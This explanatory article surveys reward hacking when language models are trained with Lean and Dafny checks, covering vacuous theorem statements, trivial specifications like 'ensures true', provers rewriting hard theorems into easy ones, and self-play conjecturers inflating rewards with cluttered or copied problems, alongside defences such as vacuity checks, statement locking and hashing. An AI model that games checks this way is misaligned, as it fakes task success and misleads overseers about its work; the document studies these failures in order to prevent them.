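Mei and Douglas developed the vacuity check after a case involving the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the origin. The Lean statement instead assumed that the list included every such zero and that their real parts kept increasing. But some of these zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none has the smallest real part and none can come first in such a list. Only the vacuity check found this contradiction; every language model used as a judge rated the translation faithful, as did the other methods Mei and Douglas compared.

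The test reuses an existing proof, so a developer could apply it during training to every proof that earns a reward, which would require a second run of Lean for each. However, if a proof rewrites the conclusion before deriving a contradiction from the assumptions, the rewriting step fails on VacQ and the proof wrongly looks genuine. The test also misses trivial conclusions, leaked answers and missing parts, because genuine proofs of those statements use the conclusion. Impossibility theorems can again cause false alarms.

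### Comparing the statement with the original problem

Finding a missing part requires reading the original problem. Language models can do this, but those in Ammanamanchi and colleagues' study raised many false alarms. On 92 problems with known errors or corrections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors when it could reason at length, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. It did best with omitted conditions and wrong definitions, and worst with translations that subtly changed the logic.

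Newer models find errors that careful people miss. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains human-reviewed Lean translations of theorems from 50 research papers, all translated by people. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the translations in three rounds and found mistakes in 11. For another seven, they found that the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed all the problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported a new one since. Larger collections take longer to clean up. By October 2, 2026, the Formal Conjectures collection had 3,604 statements and had received 511 corrections.

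*FaithformBench* (2026) tests the translator without a reference translation. It starts with reasoning steps that people have marked as valid and alters each one in a way that usually makes it wrong. The translator puts the altered step into Lean, and a prover tries to prove it. If the prover succeeds, the translation has probably lost the error, perhaps because its assumptions contradict each other. A weak prover can only make the resulting estimate of how many translations are unfaithful too low.

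Mei and Douglas combine language-model judges with their numerical and vacuity checks and reject a statement if it fails any of them. On their own collection of formulas, 4.8% of the accepted statements were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. The advantage was smaller on two outside collections, at 1.9% against 4.4% and 9.2% against 14.8%. But the combined method rejected 45% of the correct statements in their own collection, while GPT-5.5 alone rejected 18%.

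People maintaining a reference library have to review every false alarm, but a developer assembling training tasks can discard the doubtful statements, as long as this leaves enough that the policy can sometimes prove. Tan's filtered run shows how badly training can go when too few such statements remain.

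## What goes wrong when the model writes the statement it is checked against?

A policy that works on fixed statements can exploit a weak statement only when it encounters one. If the policy also writes the statements, it can earn the reward on any task by writing a weak statement instead of improving its answer. A single trick may then work on every task, and Li and colleagues expect training to amplify this kind of loophole.

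Some developers let a policy write the statement because that is the task, as when a model translates mathematics into Lean or writes specifications for programs. Others let a prover revise a statement that looks wrong.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

Lean can check whether a statement is well formed before anyone has proved it, with `sorry` as a placeholder for the missing proof. This check doesn't show whether the statement matches the original problem.

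In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained translators with two checks. Lean checked the syntax, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the translation was consistent with the problem. The reward was 1 if both accepted the translation and 0 otherwise. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and trained on only 859 problems, without using the problems' reference translations.

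The researchers also trained models with only one of the checks. This is how often each model's translations passed on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems:

| Checks used in training | Pass Lean | Pass the judge | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Both | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

With only the syntax check, the model soon wrote the same simple statement for every problem. One problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic function (a complex function with a derivative at every point) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model named its theorem `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, but the theorem's entire claim was `False`. Lean accepts this as well formed, although nobody could prove it. The reward didn't depend on a proof, so it didn't favor provable statements. If it had required a provable statement,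 `True` would have earned it just as easily.

With only the consistency check, the model copied sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge usually marked these as consistent with the problem, but they weren't Lean code.

Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with both checks raised its share of acceptable translations from 4.0% to 26.2% on ProofNet and from 2.4% to 9.6% on uproof, a set of textbook problems that the researchers kept out of training. Ordinary fine-tuning on 25,200 translated examples reached 18.9% on ProofNet and 7.5% on uproof.

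### How far to trust the judge

These scores also came from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Huang and colleagues used as the judge for evaluation. On ProofNet, it accepted 78.6% of the reference translations and rejected 79.7% of translations that a language model had deliberately spoiled. DeepSeek-V3, the judge in training, rejected 93.5% of the spoiled ones.

A judge with these error rates is more likely to accept at least one wrong translation as the translator makes more attempts. If its errors are independent, the evaluation judge has about a 16% chance (0.797⁸) of rejecting eight wrong translations in a row. Training also samples many attempts and reinforces those the judge accepts.

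To look for reward hacking, the researchers reviewed samples by hand. Among translations that compiled, people accepted 38.8% of those from the trained model, while the evaluation judge accepted 50.4%. For an earlier translator trained on examples, people accepted 25.0% and the judge accepted 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so the researchers found no evidence of hacking. But a different judge, DeepSeek-V3, set the rewards, so the comparison can't directly show whether the trained model had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

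When a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, set the rewards, more of the trained model's translations of uproof compiled (28.5% instead of 18.6%). But only 41% of those that compiled passed the consistency check, compared with 52% before, even though the same model now both set the rewards and graded the results.

Huang and colleagues' example from the model trained with both checks is a badly wrong translation of the same problem about a constant imaginary part. One of its assumptions is that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false for a set with a single point, so the statement is vacuous. Another assumption should require the imaginary part to be constant, but it requires only that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts, which is true of any function. The researchers don't report whether the judge accepted the translation.

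*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a much larger, 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, also combines a syntax check with a model that filters out inconsistent translations.

### Writing specifications for programs

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models finished Dafny programs without their specifications. The models had to add preconditions (what must hold before a method runs), postconditions and loop invariants.

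Every program meets the postcondition `ensures true`, because the condition is always true. Such a specification is useless in a larger program. When one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's specification, not its code, so it may be unable to verify a correct caller.

The reward in SpecRL has four parts:

- 0.05 if the output contains Dafny code;
- 0.15 if the code compiles;
- 0.30 if Dafny verifies it;
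- up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs.

Without a further rule, the empty specification `ensures true` would score 0.50 by passing the first three stages. A detailed specification that compiles but fails verification, perhaps because one loop invariant is missing, scores only 0.20. In a group with one empty specification and seven of these detailed ones, training would therefore favour the empty one.

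The researchers therefore give a reward of 0 to vacuous annotations such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, a precondition that no input can meet. They also give 0 if the model changes the program or uses `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. The rule has to catch less obvious vacuous annotations too, such as the postcondition `ensures m == m`, which is always true and would still get a reward of 0.50 if the rule missed it.

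### A specification that accepts wrong answers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues measure how much a specification excludes by testing it on outputs that the program can't produce. A language model proposes inputs, and the harness runs the program on them to get the right outputs. The model then proposes wrong outputs that a careless specification might allow. The score is the share of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

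One of their examples is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right output is 5, and the tests use the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3. For the empty array, they use the wrong output 99. The last row of the table adds one more specification to show what four tests can miss.

| Specification | Accepts 5 | Wrong outputs accepted | Tests passed | Reward |
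|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true`, without the zero-reward rule | Yes | 14, 100, 3, 99 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| For non-empty arrays, the result is at least as large as every element | Yes | 14, 100, 99 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The same, and the result is an element of the array | Yes | 99 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The same, and the result is −1 for an empty array | Yes | None | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| −1 if empty; otherwise an element at least as large as the last one | Yes | None | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

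All five specifications are true of the program, so Dafny can verify each of them with suitable invariants. The second accepts 14 and 100 because both are at least as large as every element. The fifth passes all four tests because the largest number in this array happens to come last. For the array [1, 4, 2], it would accept 2 as well as the correct answer, 4.

Real test suites are larger, averaging about 12 tests per program, and a language model looks for gaps and suggests more tests. The researchers built 58,256 tests for about $250. They note that a specification that rejects every test may still not be fully accurate.

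### What each part of the reward contributed

Huang, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the reward while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested it on 232 longer programs that were not used in training:

| Training | Attempts that Dafny verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| Without the tests | Below 4.4% | 19.1% |
| Without the verifier | Below 1.7% | 29.4% |
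| No reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 17.8% |

When trained without the verifier, the policy learned to write specifications that rejected more outputs, but Dafny could prove fewer of them. The tests contain only wrong outputs, so they can't penalise a specification for rejecting correct ones, and even `ensures false`, which rejects every output, would get a perfect test score.

The full reward also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, although its results remained modest. Dafny verified 10.4% of the model's attempts, up from about 5.4%, and the model's specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs, up from 18.2%.

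Another way to discourage weak specifications is to compare them with a reference. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of whether a new specification is at least as strong as the reference, meaning that it logically implies the reference. A reward based on this measure stops encouraging improvement once the policy matches the reference, which may itself be weak.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a method that searches a list for an item by name. The reference specification required only that there be a match whenever the method reports one, so a method that never reported a match would meet it. This specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with the reference-based reward added a condition about the first item in the list, which was enough for full reward, and the resulting specification rejected five. The model trained on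 the tests extended the condition to the whole list, and its specification rejected all eight.

### Proving with permission to revise the statement

Provers that reason at length before they write a proof sometimes change the theorem. This can be useful if the theorem contains a mistake, but it also lets the prover replace a hard theorem with an easy one.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, measured how often this happened while they trained provers on problems that another model invented during the run. The prover received each problem in words and in Lean, and wrote 16 proofs. In one run with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, changing the statement carried no penalty:

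| Training step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements modified at least once | 42.9% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 74.1% |

In the full method, a proof that passes gets a reward of 1 if it keeps the statement and 0.5 if it changes the statement. The model that invents the problems also gets a lower reward when the prover changes them. With these penalties, the share of modified statements stayed below 40%.

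A statement counts as modified in these figures if even one of its 16 proofs changes it, so the share of proofs that cheated could be much lower than 74%. If every proof had the same independent chance of changing its statement, a chance of about 8% would produce the 74%, and about 3% would produce the 43% at the start.

The half reward can still favor simplifying hard theorems. Suppose a policy can prove the original theorem 10% of the time and a simplified version 60% of the time. Its average reward is 0.30 if it simplifies the theorem and 0.10 if it doesn't. GRPO can also cancel the penalty. If only one of 16 proofs passes, and it passes only because it changed the statement, its advantage is +3.87 whether its reward is 0.5 or 1.

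Modifications also became more common on miniF2F despite the penalty. The share of theorems modified in at least one of 32 proofs rose after training from 7.0% to 13.1% for one prover and from 24.2% to 27.1% for another. This didn't inflate the provers' test scores, because Wang and colleagues counted every proof of a modified statement as wrong.

They chose a mild penalty because they expected a strict ban to suppress the prover's ability to correct itself. Their experiments compare the penalty only with no penalty, so they don't show how much a ban would reduce that ability.

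A developer can also let a prover object to a statement but not change it. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), an agent may edit only the proof. If it concludes that a theorem is false, it returns the theorem with a reason. In training, rewarding the policy for returning theorems would encourage it to give up on hard ones, unless it also had to prove that each returned theorem was false.

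### Fixing the statement

When a trusted statement exists, the harness can lock it, but it must also lock the definitions the statement uses. Otherwise a policy could leave "p is prime" unchanged and redefine "prime" to mean "greater than 1".

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests models on mathematical conjectures, checks submissions with a tool called Comparator. The tool compiles the trusted statement and the model's submission separately. It accepts the submission only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the trusted versions, and the proof passes Lean's kernel using only permitted axioms. If the model changes the theorem in its own copy, Comparator rejects the submission.

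*FormaTheoria* (2026), which has agents work on a large shared project, uses hashes to detect changes to existing statements. A hash is a short code that changes if the content does. The system computes one for every existing statement before an agent starts and compares them whenever the agent stops. If any hash has changed, the system rejects the work and tells the agent to restore the original statement. Just instructing agents not to edit statements would be weaker protection, since a model may change one by accident.

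Locking the statement can cause false negatives, like those of the EPFL harness that compares printed theorems. Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) note in a Lean forum discussion (*Zulip Chat Archive*) that identical text can produce different results in different files. Such errors matter less than letting the policy choose its own theorem, and developers can reduce them by giving the policy the exact file the harness will use.

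According to the Lean reference manual, Comparator's verdict, like the kernel's, is meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct. A contributor to another discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive* warns that generating the trusted file from an AI's output is "an easy trap for correctness". Locking the statement therefore works well when a prover tries to revise it, but it can't help when the model's job is to write the statement.

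### Testing the statement on known outputs

Many specifications can be tested because a computer can evaluate them on particular inputs and outputs. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) separates two requirements, that a specification accept every intended output and that it reject every other one. It is easy to check that a specification accepts a known correct output, but there is usually no limit to the number of wrong outputs it must reject. The paper's system therefore tries random outputs and small changes to the correct one to find any that the specification wrongly accepts.

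Another method is to put bugs into the program and see whether the specification detects them. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) does this, but calls the result a proxy and not a definitive measure. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which an empty specification misleadingly scored 0.09 because the verifier failed on one altered program for an unrelated reason. A single score also doesn't show what to repair. In the same example, the precondition was too strict and the postcondition too weak, so they needed opposite changes.

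Tests on outputs have an advantage over a language-model judge as a source of rewards, because persuasive wording can't change the result. But they cover only what the harness can run. Huang, Zhang and colleagues had to drop 17% of the otherwise suitable training programs because the harness couldn't run the programs' specifications as tests.

### Judging the statement with a second model

A judge can handle almost any statement, including those with no outputs to test, but it makes more mistakes. Mei and Douglas found that 9.2% to 31.0% of the translations Claude Opus 4.6 accepted were wrong, depending on the collection. Judging 16 translations at once saves money, but it raised the error rates of both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on all three collections.

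Nobody had trained a policy to fool these judges. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which studied two models on 303 logic problems, found that a judge caught obvious fabrication but missed subtle manipulation. Training against such a judge would reward subtle manipulation.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) rely less on a judge's opinion. They translate a rule into formal logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Among rules from two Texas legal codes, those that failed this test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as those that passed.

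This test would be a poor reward on its own. The statement `False` translates into English as a contradiction and back into `False`, so the two formal versions match whatever the original problem was. A developer would still have to compare the English version with the original problem.

### Intentions that these checks can't capture

SpecRL gets the expected outputs by running the program, so a specification can earn a full score by describing a bug. If a method meant to find the largest number returned the first one instead, the tests would treat the first number as correct. To catch this, someone has to supply outputs that reflect what the program should do.

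Tests on outputs also don't show whether a specification is useful to a reader. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) compared specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5 with manual ones for 110 programs. Some of the model's specifications were closer to the code and described the intended result less directly. Both kinds can pass the same tests, but a specification that repeats the code's steps is more likely to repeat its mistakes. A list of inputs and outputs also doesn't show how long a program takes or whether it leaks secret data while it runs.

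In mathematics, the original problem may be wrong. One problem that Mei and Douglas examined claims that for certain functions f, a single constant C satisfies

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C|z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1, where k runs from 0 to m. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, this becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails when z is close enough to 0. The Lean translation was faithful, and every language-model judge accepted it. The problem's author had probably meant to write f(z)/f(0) in place of the 1, but a translator that made this correction would no longer match the text it was supposed to translate.

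## What happens when a model is rewarded for inventing problems?

In self-play, the training system makes up its own tasks, whereas a model that translates a problem or writes a specification starts from a task that someone else chose. A model called the conjecturer is trained to invent statements for a prover to practise on. The prover attempts each statement several times, and Lean checks the attempts. The correct proofs train the prover, and the results also determine the conjecturer's reward.

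Developers reward models for inventing problems because a prover eventually stops learning from a fixed list of theorems. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) describes a prover that could prove about 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal statements. Of the 2.5 million proofs it wrote for statements it hadn't yet solved, only 131 were correct. When a conjecturer supplied new statements, the prover proved at least 47% of them.

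Lean doesn't measure whether a statement is worth proving, so the conjecturer's reward needs another source. The obvious candidate is the solve rate, the share of the prover's attempts that pass within the time limit. It requires no extra checking, because the harness already checks those attempts, and it changes as the prover improves. It also relates to how much the prover can learn, since under GRPO a group of attempts that all pass or all fail provides no learning signal.

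### Five invented problems

Suppose the prover can't yet show that 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (1 + 2 + … + n)². To help it, a conjecturer proposes five statements about natural numbers, and the prover attempts each one eight times. Let s be the fraction of attempts that solve a given statement. The last three columns show the conjecturer's reward under schemes that favor solved problems (s), unsolved problems (1 − s), and problems of intermediate difficulty (1 − s, but 0 if s is 0 or 1).

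| Statement | s | Solved | Unsolved | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² + n + 41 is always prime | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| n is a square, or n² + 1 is prime, or n(n + 1) is even | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 | 4/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If a and b are even, so is a + b | 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| n + 0 = n | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for 1 + 2 + … + n is the useful one, because it simplifies the right-hand side of the target theorem. None of the three schemes gives it the highest reward.

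If a conjecturer is rewarded whenever its problems are solved, training favours trivial statements such as n + 0 = n. Harder problems earn it nothing extra, and the statement `True` would earn the maximum reward.

Rewarding a model for unsolved problems favours false claims, such as the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. For n = 40, the expression equals 1,681, or 41². The statement `False` would earn the same reward, as would a garbled statement or a true one about numbers so large that Lean can't finish checking the proof in time. Some timeouts are unavoidable, and a solve rate of 0 doesn't show whether a statement is false, deep or merely slow to check.

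Rewarding intermediate difficulty excludes problems that are too easy or too hard, and many self-play systems use some version of this reward. Here it favours the statement with three clauses. The statement is easy to prove once the prover picks the last clause, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but attempts that start with the clauses about squares or primes fail. The difficulty comes from these unhelpful clauses, and learning to find the right one does little to help the model prove a theorem about cubes.

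Problems that are slow to check can still earn a reward. If the prover solves a statement every time but only one check in eight finishes, the measured solve rate is 1/8 and the conjecturer gets 0.875. A vacuous statement earns the same reward if the prover finds the contradiction in the assumptions once in eight attempts.

Eight attempts also give a noisy estimate of a statement's difficulty. If the prover has a 1/8 chance of proving a statement, all eight attempts fail about 34% of the time, and the conjecturer then gets no reward for a problem of the intended difficulty.

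### Longer instead of deeper

Minimo, a system from 2024, learned mathematics from axioms alone. It started with a randomly initialised model and worked in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. It could generate only well-formed conjectures, and training encouraged ones that were hard but provable. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026), the conjectures tended to become longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

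Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) started from pre-trained language models and worked in Lean and in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It ran for more than 50 rounds, compared with five for Minimo, so the conjecturer had far more time to drift. One model played both roles. As conjecturer, it received a proved theorem, its proof and a lemma that the proof used, and wrote a related statement. STP then trained the conjecturer only on statements that met three conditions:

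- the prover's solve rate was above 0 and no higher than 1/4;
- a correct proof of the statement used the given lemma;
- the statement passed what Dong and Ma call "elegancy filters".

Only the cluttered statement among the five in the table meets the first condition, which is why the other conditions are needed. The lemma condition keeps conjectures close to existing mathematics, although a proof can use a lemma without needing it. Chen and Li describe the elegancy filters as heuristics that remove artificially complicated statements. STP also dropped some inputs at random when their lemma came up too often, so that training wouldn't narrow to a few proof techniques.

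STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs in its Lean run. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a prover on its own correct proofs. The conjectures were meant to be varied, but *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a paper on another conjecture generator, reports that they tended to cluster on particular topics even when the starting theorems were diverse.

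### Adding a judge of relevance and clarity

Bailey, Wen and colleagues argued in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (April 2026) that self-play stalls in long runs because the conjecturer learns to exploit a reward based only on the solve rate. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a language model, the Guide, that scores each problem the conjecturer invents. The prover, the conjecturer and the Guide all started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and training updated only the prover and the conjecturer.

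The aim was to solve as many of the 3,323 fixed target theorems as possible. To choose these targets, the researchers started with a large set of machine-translated problems and removed those that existing provers solved easily, those whose negation a prover could prove, and those that GPT-5 mini judged unsolvable. They told GPT-5 mini to count a theorem with contradictory assumptions as solvable, so some of the targets may be vacuous.

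In each round, the prover attempts every target eight times. For each target it has never solved, the conjecturer sees the theorem and writes a simpler one that should help to prove it. The prover attempts this eight times too. The conjecturer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

The first factor, R_solve, is 1 − s, except that it is 0 if the prover never solves the problem or if the problem's solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.

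For the second factor, the Guide gives three scores. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has assumptions it doesn't need and 0 if it has none. Then

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

except that R_guide is 0 whenever complexity is 3 or 4. The highest possible value is 8. The harness then rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1.

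This reward can finally favour the useful statement among the five. Suppose the Guide scores the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n at 4 for relevance, 0 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Its R_guide is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and its reward before rescaling is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. The rubric assigns a complexity of at least 3 to a conclusion with several unrelated "or" clauses, so the cluttered statement earns 0. The claim about primes earns 0 because nobody can prove it, and the two easy statements earn 0 if they fall in the top 30%.

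The rubric has gaps of its own. A clear but irrelevant statement still gets 3 points out of 8, so with a solve rate of 1/8 it earns 0.875 × 3, or about 2.6. It also has no item for contradictory assumptions. A vacuous statement with a short, relevant conclusion could get full marks, because all its assumptions are needed to reach the contradiction.

Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric by trial and error. In a long test run, they read the invented problems, noted the flaws and changed the Guide's instructions to mark such problems down. The Guide doesn't show that a language model can recognise a bad problem unaided, because people had already found the main ways in which this conjecturer went wrong and described them in the rubric.

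### What happened without the judge

To measure what the Guide contributed, the researchers repeated the run with R_solve as the conjecturer's only reward. The share of invented problems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' values.

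The conjecturer without the Guide also produced far more problems that the prover could solve and train on, yet the prover solved fewer target problems. The run without the Guide looked better by the usual signs of successful self-play, such as plenty of solvable problems of suitable difficulty.

The researchers compared the versions by cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the prover had solved at least once. They fitted a curve to each run,

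R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the number of proofs generated so far, R₀ is the initial solve rate, and C_mid and B set the curve's midpoint and steepness. A is the ceiling that the curve would approach with unlimited training.

| Version | Conjecturer sees the target | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
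| Conjecturer not trained | Yes | No | Below both, above plain reinforcement learning |
| No target shown | No | No | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

The Guide's advantage of 1.6 points is small for such a large change in the problems. The researchers treat differences of less than 1.1% with caution, because the fitted ceiling varies by about that much when they drop a random half of the data. The ceiling for the main run also fell by 1.6% when they left out the last 30% of its data. The full version's lead at every point in training is better evidence for the Guide. The low rate of "or" statements is weaker evidence of quality, since the rubric penalises them.

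Showing the conjecturer a target mattered more. Without a target or a Guide, it still produced many problems that were difficult for the prover, but they did not help solve the targets. When the conjecturer was left untrained, its problems did not become increasingly cluttered, but the prover soon learned to solve the kinds it offered. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses an untrained conjecturer when it works on a hard problem.

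### Comparison with plain reinforcement learning

Bailey and colleagues first tuned three methods that train only on the targets and chose the strongest as their baseline. This method makes the prover's correct proofs more likely, but only on problems the prover solves in at most half its attempts. SGS trains its prover the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the invented problems.

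SGS reached a ceiling 7% higher than the baseline's. After 6.3 million generated proofs, or about 200 rounds, its 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts per target. This is stronger evidence of the value of long practice on particular theorems than of general ability, because the smaller model had trained on the targets throughout the run.

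The baseline left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million proofs. SGS solved almost 10% of these, but it had generated 8 million by then. The researchers also ran STP's published code on the same targets, and SGS overtook it after about 1 million proofs.

As the prover got closer to solving a target, more of the problems invented for that target became suitable for training. This would happen if the invented problems were useful, but also if the prover were improving on the whole topic for some other reason, because related problems would then become solvable at about the same time.

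The prover often got caught in infinite loops when it used Lean's `try` tactic, which runs another tactic and carries on if that one fails. The researchers therefore set the harness to give a reward of 0 to any proof that contained `try`. This rule rejects some correct proofs, but the prover can usually avoid the tactic, as the policy in the planted-error experiment avoided the formula marker.

### When all eight attempts are the same

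The conjecturer's reward also depends on variety in the prover's attempts. Entropy measures this variety. It is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs and close to zero when the model nearly always writes the same thing. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy because it keeps raising the probability of outputs that already work.

If the prover attempts each problem in only one way, its eight attempts will be nearly identical. They will all pass or all fail, so the solve rate will be 0 or 1. SGS gives the conjecturer no reward for either rate, so the conjecturer has no signal to learn from, however good its problems are.

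Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with its group, as GRPO does. The prover's entropy collapsed, its solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the conjecturer stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as that of training with CISPO and no invented problems. With the method used in the main run, entropy stayed stable and the conjecturer kept learning.

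The researchers suggest that new problems keep the prover's attempts varied, and that this variety in turn gives the conjecturer a usable reward. They think CISPO could still work with added protection, such as an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, but they did not test this.

### Rewarding a problem for where it moves the prover

A prover can learn very different things from two problems with the same solve rate. The paper *CompassPlay* (September 2026) therefore replaces rewards based on difficulty with an estimate of how much a problem helps the prover on reference problems that represent the real goal.

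The estimate uses gradients. Let L be the prover's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower when the prover is more likely to write them. Let g be the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to the invented problem. A small training step on the invented problem changes the prover's parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The resulting fall in the reference loss is approximately

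L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

where g_ref is the gradient of L. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practising the invented problem also improves the prover on the reference problems.

The dot product g · g_ref can also be high just because g is long. If g_ref = (1, 0), a problem with gradient (1, 0) is perfectly aligned and has a dot product of 1, while a problem with gradient (3, 4) is less aligned but has a dot product of 3. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the first problem and 0.6 for the second.

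In coding, the reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems that the conjecturer never saw. The cosine reward beat the usual difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests, averaged over three runs of each. The mathematics result is less certain because mathematics scores under the cosine reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs.

For theorem proving, the researchers used the same 3,323 targets as SGS but arranged the training differently. The conjecturer saw a seed theorem that the prover had already solved, and the prover's proof of it supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match that gradient is to propose the seed again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were close copies of their seeds. In an audit of round 39, 77.5% differed from their seeds only in names and spacing.

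To stop this, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the Jaccard similarity between the conjecture and its seed. J is the number of distinct tokens the two share, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. From round 60 on, fewer than 0.5% of conjectures were close copies.

| Conjecturer's reward | Share of copies at round 115 | Average extra targets solved, compared with the difficulty reward |
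|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone worked less well than rewarding difficulty, so the gradients contributed something that difference from the seed did not. By round 150, the model trained with the combined reward had solved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for the model trained with the difficulty reward. It also reached the latter's final total with 40% fewer GPU-hours. But the difference of 21 targets is less than 1% of the list, and the researchers ran each method only once, so chance could account for much of it.

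The novelty factor is also a proxy. Suppose a seed has 20 distinct tokens, and the conjecturer repeats it with an irrelevant clause that adds 20 new ones. J falls to 20/40, so the novelty factor rises from 0 to 0.5. If the padding hardly changes the proof, the cosine stays high and the conjecturer earns about half the full reward. The factor removes the incentive to copy seeds exactly, but it could bring back an incentive to make statements needlessly complicated.

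### Self-play as a walk on a graph

In June 2026, Chen and Li asked when self-play can be guaranteed to keep expanding what a prover knows. They treat theorems as points on a graph and join some pairs that provers find about equally hard. The conjecturer takes a known theorem and moves at random to one of its neighbours. Their result needs five assumptions:

1. Training starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known.
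2. A prover trained on enough examples from a collection can prove nearly all of that collection, each with a success rate of at least p. The share it misses is at most ε.
3. For every prover of the type under consideration, the success rates on two neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The system can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite, and every finite set of theorems has many links leading out of it, amounting to at least a fraction 1/κ of all the link ends in the set.

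In each round, if p is 0.8, the prover succeeds on a known theorem at least 80% of the time, so by the third assumption it succeeds on a neighbour at least 40% of the time. In ten attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of failing to prove the neighbour. The neighbour's proof joins the training set, the prover trains again, and it can then prove the neighbour's own neighbours in the same way.

Under these assumptions, the guaranteed number of provable theorems is multiplied in each round by

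((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

For example, if the graph is an endless tree in which every theorem has four neighbours, κ is 2. With ε = 0.05, the factor is (0.95/0.875)², or about 1.18, so the guaranteed number grows by 18% a round. If ε is above 0.125, the factor drops below 1 and the guarantee fails.

The fifth assumption is essential. If the theorems formed a single line instead of a tree, a known stretch would have only two links leading out, and each round could add at most two theorems. Nobody knows whether the theorems that a real conjecturer can reach are more like a line or a tree.

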